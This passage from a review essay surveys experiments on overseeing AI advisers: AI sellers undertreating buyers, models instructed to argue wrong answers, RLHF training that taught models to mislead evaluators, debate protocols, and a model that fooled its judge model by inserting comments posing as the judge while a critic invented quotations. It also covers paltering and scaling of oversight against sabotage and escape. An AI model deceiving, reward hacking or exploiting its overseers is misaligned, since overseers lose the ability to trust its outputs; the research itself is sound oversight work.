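| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The model's objective mattered far more than verifiability or reputation. People varied, and some responded to the rules, whereas copies of the model given the same instruction nearly all behaved the same way. Honest AI sellers maximising the total payoff often charged so little that they lost money, so a real business would be unlikely to keep using them.

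The AI buyers did little to discipline sellers, because they looked at prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. In one-round games under verifiability, sellers with no stated objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every buyer traded. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, which made both treatments equally profitable, and no buyer traded. Refusing turned out to be wise, because those sellers intended to undertreat despite the equal profits.

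Erlei and Meub also report that reputation hurt buyers who faced self-interested sellers. Over 16 rounds, each group of four buyers earned $55 with reputation and $160 without it. Reputation probably didn't cause this difference, because buyers in the markets without it must have had fewer big problems, which would have raised their earnings however the sellers behaved. If sellers undertreat everyone and half the problems are big, a market can average at most $12 a round, but the markets without reputation averaged about $15.

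How far the cheating would carry over to real customers is also uncertain. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", told the model to find a strategy, and reminded sellers when they had no legal duty to solve the problem. Even a seller with no stated objective had strong hints that it was playing a game for money. In Erlei's experiments with human buyers, the model cheated even though the instructions said that real people's earnings were at stake, but it had been told to maximise the seller's payoff. Sellers in the 16-round markets nearly always undertreated, but a single sentence about fairness or total payoff cut undertreatment to 13% or less, and customers usually can't see whether a seller has been given such a sentence.

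## People advised by a single AI model that argues for wrong answers

In Erlei's experiments, people buying from AI sellers could only accept or refuse a price. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can also question it and ask for its reasons. Whether that protects them depends on how well they can judge the replies, which come from the same model they are trying to check.

Researchers study this situation with a setup called consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave a judge a question about a science fiction story that the judge had not read, with two possible answers. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of the answers, picked at random. The consultant could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could keep asking questions for a small deduction in points. The main experiment used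 human consultants, many of them from a university debating team, as stand-ins for future AI models.

Judges reached the right answer 74% of the time. They would have scored 50% by always believing the consultant, so questioning helped. In 52% of the judges' errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The software guaranteed that the quoted words were in the story, but the consultant chose which words the judge saw. Judges did better when the AI model GPT-4 played the consultant. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that judges will do worse as advisers become more skilled.

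*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as these judges. But people who use AI models usually consult the same one many times, so they might learn how much to trust it.

### Learning whether to trust an adviser

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

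Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and authorised it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

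- Experiment 1 (123 students) showed participants the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about.
- Experiment 2 (128 students) was the same, except that participants never saw the correct answers.
- Experiment 3 (420 students) showed the correct answers to about half the participants, chosen at random. The fifth question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.
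- Experiment 4 (263 adults recruited online) compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and showed everyone the correct answers.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

| Experiment | Participant's original answer | Saw correct answers | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Never right |
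|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Participants who saw the correct answers followed a helpful model far more often than an unhelpful one (67% against 21% in the third experiment). Without that feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. A model that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 48% of students to give up an answer they had been sure of. The figure was 38% for a model that had always been right, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

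The figures for questions people were unsure about overstate the adviser's influence, because some people would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. Average confidence was about 0.2 in the first two experiments, which gives 40%, and 0.95 in the third, which gives about 3%. The 48% in the third experiment therefore suggests a stronger influence than the 61% in the first.

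Even students who had seen the adviser fail four times may not have ignored it completely. Jones and colleagues report that the 21% was not significantly above chance, but 21% of roughly 50 students is about ten people, and chance would account for only one or two.

Feedback apparently also made students more likely to believe a helpful adviser's first false claim. In the third experiment, the helpful adviser was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 67% of the students who knew its record and 38% of those who did not. Madoff's investors were in a similar position, since he had paid out reliably for years.

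Participants trusted the model before it had built a good record. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation, and this rose only to 90% after it had given four right answers. This fits Levine's theory that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. But students without feedback had some grounds for suspicion. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. They often rejected its wrong answers, yet they went on trusting it. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

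Some students did establish that the adviser's claims were false, which Fata's patients could not do, but they still could not tell whether it was lying or mistaken. In the first experiment, they rated the chance that the always-wrong model had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9.

The researchers could provide feedback because they had chosen questions with known answers. People often ask AI models about things they don't know, and may find out late or never whether the advice was good, so the conditions without feedback are probably closer to ordinary use in this respect. The experiments were artificial in other ways. Students earned course credit whatever they answered, and their conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so they might have been less careful than they would be about a medical decision.

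### Human advisers

Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when the adviser was a person. A good record made GPT-5 more persuasive but made little difference for human advisers. People may expect a machine to keep behaving as it has before. Human advisers may also have explained even their correct answers badly, so that being right did little for their reputation.

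These advisers were other participants and knew no more than the people they advised. In 48% of conversations, they had to argue against the answer they had originally given. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be more persuasive than an amateur, but not how it would compare with someone like an expert witness.

### When the truth has an advantage

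Questioning an adviser should help people if false answers are harder to defend than true ones. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether its current answer was right. When the AI adviser argued for the truth, it persuaded 81% of the participants who disagreed with it. When it argued for a falsehood, it persuaded 71%.

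This advantage was larger for people who were more confident in their original answer. The researchers estimated that the truth was about 1 percentage point more persuasive to someone 50% confident and about 17 points more persuasive to someone 90% confident. One-line hints produced no advantage, so the advantage seems to have come from the conversations.

The advantage would protect few of the participants' answers. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those were wrong. So about 12% of all their answers were both correct and given with that much confidence.

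Some of the advantage may also have come from conversations in which the model stopped defending the false answer and agreed with the participant. GPT-4.5 did this occasionally in the first three experiments, including in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer to the sourdough question. GPT-5 never did it in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. Without the conversations in which the model stopped defending the false answer, the pooled advantage falls just short of statistical significance (p = .053).

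Arguing for a false answer reduced human advisers' success more than GPT-5's. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst, at 26%, with false answers they had rejected themselves. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false.

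### What helped people resist

Besides feedback and confidence in a correct answer, enjoying effortful thinking helped people resist persuasion slightly. In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait were persuaded about 4 percentage points less often. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability started with better answers but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of these ratings were "advanced", so this result does not show how real experts would do.

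Being able to question the model did not help overall. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students to accept a wrong answer, while one-line hints persuaded 17%. A conversation lets people test a claim, but it also lets the model argue for it, and here the arguments apparently had the greater effect.

The model's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when its first message complimented the participant's reasoning. The researchers did not vary flattery experimentally, so they cannot say whether it caused the difference. Appeals to authority did not help the model, although an expert's credentials sometimes influenced mock jurors.

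*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes to limit the effect of persuasion by having a person accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks. For example, a false claim with a 20% chance of passing each check would have a 0.8% chance of passing three, if the checks are independent. This would help only where someone can devise checks that the model's arguments don't influence.

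### Whether the adviser should be wrong half the time

Some researchers doubt that consultancy is a fair baseline for judging other methods, because nobody would deliberately use an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the adviser choose its own answer. Developers would train it to be as convincing as possible and then accept whichever answer it chose. Roger argues that this can work even if the model is trying to deceive them, because a model rewarded for convincing people will tell the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for.

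Suppose arguments for the true answer convince a judge 80% of the time and arguments for the false one 60% of the time. If a coin toss decides which answer the adviser defends, the judge is right 80% of the time when the adviser defends the true answer and 40% of the time when the adviser defends the false one, or 60% overall. Under Roger's method, the adviser chooses the answer more likely to convince the judge, and the judge accepts that choice. Here the adviser always chooses the true answer, so the judge is right 100% of the time. If the two percentages are reversed, the coin toss gives 40% accuracy and Roger's method gives zero.

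Roger's method therefore depends on the truth being more convincing than falsehood. Akbir Khan, who also works on scalable oversight, replied that there is no reason to assume this in consultancy. He said he could make a plausible case to a non-expert that the square root of three is rational, and another that it is irrational. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, true and false answers were about equally persuasive when people were unsure, which supports Khan. The results support Roger more when people were already confident of the right answer, but those people need an adviser less.

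One of the researchers behind the debate experiments also replied to Roger, saying that the coin toss was only a way to measure how much a judge learns. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 90%. A judge who catches half the model's errors but wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.5 × 10, or 86%, and looks worse despite being the only one of the two who catches any errors. With a coin toss, a judge who accepts everything scores 50%. Roger agreed that this made sense for developing a method, but still wanted anyone proposing one for real use to compare it with the best alternative.

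Comparing judges with a coin toss shows whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, and comparing them with Roger's baseline shows whether a method improves on trusting the model. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also let the adviser choose its answer, but didn't train it to be convincing. When the model chose the wrong answer, the judges, which were weaker AI models, were much less accurate if it advised them alone than if it debated an opponent.

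*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses a third baseline, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither adviser responds to the other. Comparing this baseline with debate shows how much the rebuttals contribute.

### Models that nobody told to mislead

Jones and colleagues told their models to argue for wrong answers, but ordinary training can also make a model misleading. Roger notes that training on human feedback resembles his proposal, because it rewards a model for answers that people find convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effects of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

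Researchers trained a small model to choose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for it. They rewarded the model when people were likely to approve of its argument. They predicted approval first from people's judgments of similar arguments and then from general preferences between chatbot answers.

They trained another small model to write programs. They had too few human ratings for this task, but they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. So they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

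People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers or faulty programs.

| Task | Basis for the reward | Before training | After training |
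|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selected quotations, and contradicted itself less. The second wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students devised. One faulty program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt, but the students' own tests did not expose it. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who deliberately designed cars to pass a known test, this model came to pass the students' tests because its training had rewarded it for passing similar ones.

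The freelancers had little time for passages of several thousand words, and the programming result comes from only ten students (p = .049). But participants spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so carelessness does not explain the change. They also had a financial reason to be accurate; freelancers, for example, earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

These results count somewhat against Roger's proposal, because a model free to choose its answer became more convincing without choosing the true answer much more often. They are not decisive, since a small model may not have been able to identify the true answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Rewarding correctness requires the developer to know the right answers or have a way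 to check outcomes, such as a thorough set of program tests.

*Machine Bullshit* later found that other models also gave more misleading answers after training on human feedback.

Models told to mislead may behave differently from models that become misleading in training. Wen and colleagues, whose model became misleading in training, tested its faulty programs with a detector that almost perfectly identifies those from a model trained to write them. The detector did little better than chance. The same uncertainty applies to Benton and colleagues' *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), in which people made business decisions with help from a model told to steer them wrongly. Such experiments can show how well a model misleads people when told to, but not how often it would do so without being told.

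### Overseers who have already seen the answer

An overseer usually knows the model's answer before checking it, and may then look mainly for evidence that it is right, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with models that gave their own answers and were right 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

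In the first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. Each person had one question on which that original answer was wrong, and 72 of them still got it right. For 20 of the 72, the model changed its answer during the conversation. Another 40, about a fifth of all participants, caught it in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. That method would fail against a model that was consistently wrong.

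Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model's original answer was wrong.

An earlier 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This strategy works less well as models learn more of what people know.

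In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, since accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

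The later participants also became more confident in the model's wrong answers, even though they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. This makes it less likely that people trust AI models in such experiments only because they have nothing at stake.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, but the sources may also have been misleading. GPT-4 may have got some questions wrong because the most accessible information about them points to the wrong answer, in which case an unbiased researcher could make the same mistake. It would be better to compare these people with others who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, but only ten people did so, which is too few to settle the question. They were right 73% of the time. Two did better than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others did worse than nearly everyone.

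Hiding the model's answer from overseers would not always prevent this bias, because they may guess it. For example, someone assessing whether a model shares its developer's goals can expect it to answer that it does, and may be inclined to believe this because the model is usually right about other things.

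## Two AI models arguing before a judge who knows less

Someone who questions a single AI model depends on that model for all the answers. Debate adds a second model, which wins if it can show that the first one is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### How debate is meant to work

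Two models each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the models to win. After training, developers can use a model's answer without holding a debate.

"AI safety via debate" (Irving et al.) gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises the objection most likely to win, so the judge hears one short line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones, rather than everything that matters about both places.

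Counting primes shows how debate could help a judge who knows much less than the debaters. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, picks a false one. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only had to do some addition and one simple test, and Alice could have avoided losing only by telling the truth at the start.

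Debate relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds in the prime-number example because a false total must contain a false part, and Bob can find it. Irving and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test in other settings. They worry that people might reject a true argument because it contradicts their beliefs, and suggest that a majority vote of several judges might help.

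"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. The program identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, and had to commit to a false digit in advance. This was a much easier case than judging language models, which can make things up.

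### The comparison with a courtroom

Debate resembles a trial with opposing experts, but the debaters can choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one. A debater is also meant to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. People may find that rule unnatural and keep believing a debater whose other points sounded good.

In some mock trials, an opposing expert made jurors doubt sound and flawed testimony alike. The same effect would be a serious problem in a debate between AI models, because a judge who doubts both sides can only guess.

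Cullen O'Keefe points out in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that courts don't let the two sides use every relevant argument. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead, confuse or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other rules restrict evidence about a person's character, past convictions or religious beliefs. O'Keefe suggests training AI debaters to avoid the kinds of argument that courts have found harmful, or having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees the debate.

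A mediator could probably recognise an attack on an opponent's character without knowing the subject. Removing misleading technical arguments would be much harder, because the mediator would face the same knowledge gap as the judge. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, real judges were as willing to admit flawed research as sound research.

### Why hidden texts mattered

In early experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges answer questions about a long passage. Michael and colleagues later got better results with longer debates about stories that only the debaters could read. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped in this setting. That year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits on tasks without a hidden text.

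Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that debaters helped partly by finding the right quotation. If the question is whether a character knew about a theft, for example, one debater can quote the line in which he hides the stolen watch, and the judge will understand it immediately. That judge only needed to be shown the evidence, but many overseers, like Monica Flagg, would not be able to interpret it.

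### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. People recruited online made 507 judgments about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each other, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

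About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed may think that a crash in 2000 involved a test flight, when it was a commercial flight. Everyone chose between the two statements before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. Some then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. The table shows how often participants were right.

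| Method | Before | After the debate or advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Debate on its own raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (p = .028), while a single adviser made no significant difference. But judging from the percentages, the debate group had only 92 people, and its initial accuracy was unusually low. A group that size guessing at random would match or beat its final score of 57.6% about 9% of the time. The difference between the debate and single-adviser groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

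Combining all three groups that read debates gives a steadier estimate. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% before any discussion. That is clearly better than guessing, but these judges were still wrong about two times in five.

Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% afterward, which is too small a difference to show that the benefit carries over.

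Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but the gain of almost 20 points exaggerates what voting added. The votes came from people who had already read debates, apparently in groups of about three. Individually, they were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% afterwards, so weighting their votes added only about four points to their final accuracy. Voting also lowered the starting accuracy. If three people judge independently, their majority is right 46% of the time when each is right 47% of the time, and 66% of the time when each is right 61% of the time.

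Discussion after the debate did not help significantly, although it had helped mock jurors tell a strong expert from a weak one. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Among people at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a smaller gain on COVID-19, a subject that people had stronger views about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 sessions with a single adviser.

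Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. A single adviser lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%, while debate raised it from 64% to 71%. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not significant.

Only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer kept it after a single adviser argued against it. In the debates, judges also heard the case for the right answer. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

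Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%.

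### Weaker AI models as judges

Developers can't pay people to judge every answer a model gives in training, so they often use another model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help model judges. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, and several others hardly changed.

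The stronger models' training data probably included many of the facts, which would explain why they started at around 85% and had little to gain. This may also be why, in Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, much more often than the human judges.

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels, after instructing some to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. Discussion lowered accuracy from 51% to 48% on panels of seven copies of one model, a difference that could be chance, and raised it from 58% to 64% on panels of different models. On the panels of copies, judges tended to give in to the majority, and those that were right gave in more often than those that were wrong. Agreement between copies of a model adds little evidence, much like agreement between Goldman's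 experts who follow one another. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge decide whether to reward an answer. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic endorsed or disputed the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution for three of five combinations of models, and made no difference for the other two.

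The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge had begun summarising the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem, much as a juror might defer to an expert.

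Further rebuttals made almost no difference, since judges reached the same verdict in at least 94% of cases after hearing only the opening statements. This fits poorly with the original proposal, in which long exchanges let a weak judge settle hard questions. But these critics were free to agree with a correct solution and had not been trained to win, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a judge would cope with a determined liar. Five combinations are also too few to establish a general rule.

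### Debaters who learn the judge's weaknesses

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker judge model that never saw the correct answers decided whether to reward it. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

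Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By about a third of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

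The critic learned to exploit the judge too. The judge favoured long arguments, so in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward depended on disagreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the other side of misreading the question.

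Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit when they get no worked examples. The debaters in the experiments with human judges had no training against those judges, so the gains Carro and Rahman found may shrink once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what persuades people.

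### Wider gaps between judge and debater

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes stronger. They used the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. They measured models' general ability with ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. They then had models of different strengths play four games that represent oversight.

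They also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a 51% chance overall. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% in spotting sabotaged code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. All four estimates were lower for stronger systems.

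Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two answers picks the right one half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges, and stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because the debaters argue against each other, but they warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge instead.

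### True statements that mislead

A debate can end in the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false impression. Suppose two models debate whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and it does. The model on the winning side may have 20 accurate arguments and need only three. It could palter, which means misleading with true statements, by choosing the three that make a rival manufacturer look careless. The other model gains nothing by objecting, because the statements are true and the objection would not change the verdict.

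*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its version of debate, one model reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge estimates a challenged probability from a limited number of samples, so it must allow for small errors. The first model can therefore shift every report slightly in one direction and still win. Each shift conveys very little, but the total conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

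Holland and colleagues propose that the second model also look for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only this strategy. They show that a debater could mislead in this way, but they did not test whether language models do.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate is supposed to spare the judge from checking a whole argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first error is in a particular lemma. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference. The judge may be able to check whether this step follows from the previous ones without knowing what all the terms mean.

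This might fail because the judge misses a flaw in a step that looks logical, or because Bob cannot find the flaw. In the prime example, he always knew which half of the range was wrong. But an argument can be so tangled that he cannot find the wrong step even though he knows the conclusion is false, and then he has nothing to show the judge. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated and have proposed more complicated forms of debate to deal with them.

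*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment that divided each argument among several judges, each of whom saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How many checks are enough

An overseer with only one model can still require a claim to pass a series of small checks, a procedure that computer scientists call an interactive proof. If the checks are independent and a false claim passes each one with probability *p*, it passes all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. The overseer can keep this probability below a chosen risk *r* by requiring more than log *r* / log *p* checks.

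| Chance that a false claim passes one check | Checks for a risk below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 80% | 14 | 21 | 31 |
| 90% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 688 |

The overseer needs a reason to believe the figure in the first column. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and picks one at random to check against the records. If the schedule breaks 20 of 100 requirements, each random check has an 80% chance of missing the problem, however persuasive the model is. Fourteen checks bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, the organiser would need 299 random checks to get below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 100.

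The table can be badly wrong if the checks are not independent. Suppose a false claim passes a single check half the time on average, but one false claim in ten contains a kind of error the overseer never recognises, so it passes every check. About 10% of false claims would then pass all seven checks, compared with about 1% if the checks were independent. Adding more checks would never bring the share below 10%. Hair examiners had this problem when colleagues with the same training repeated their comparisons.

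The calculation works even without independence, as long as the chance of passing each check is at most *p* whatever happened in the earlier ones. The organiser can guarantee this by making a new random choice each time and checking it correctly. If the model's answers influence which requirement comes next, the guarantee may no longer hold.

People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. Suppose a check passes a false claim with probability *q* when done correctly, and the person does it correctly with probability *c*. In the worst case, every mistake lets the false claim through, so it passes with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 50% and *c* is 90%, this probability is 55%, and the overseer needs eight checks instead of seven to bring the risk below 1%.

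That is only one extra check, but if any mistake leads to rejection, a true claim survives eight checks only 43% of the time. With 99% reliability, seven checks are enough, and a true claim survives them 93% of the time. Adding checks to catch more false claims therefore works well only if each check is easy enough for the person to get right almost every time.

Several small checks can be better than one complete check if the complete one is hard to carry out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares two ways to check the product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole calculation would catch any error, but the paper assumes that a person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the risk of missing an error is up to 6.2%. Five random checks, each of which misses an error at most half the time when done correctly, reduce that risk to 3.3% for the same total effort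 and still accept a correct answer at least 91% of the time. This result depends on how hard the paper assumes the full calculation to be. If it were half as demanding, redoing it once would have a risk of 3.4% and would accept correct answers more often than the five checks.

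## How AI models differ from human experts and fraudsters

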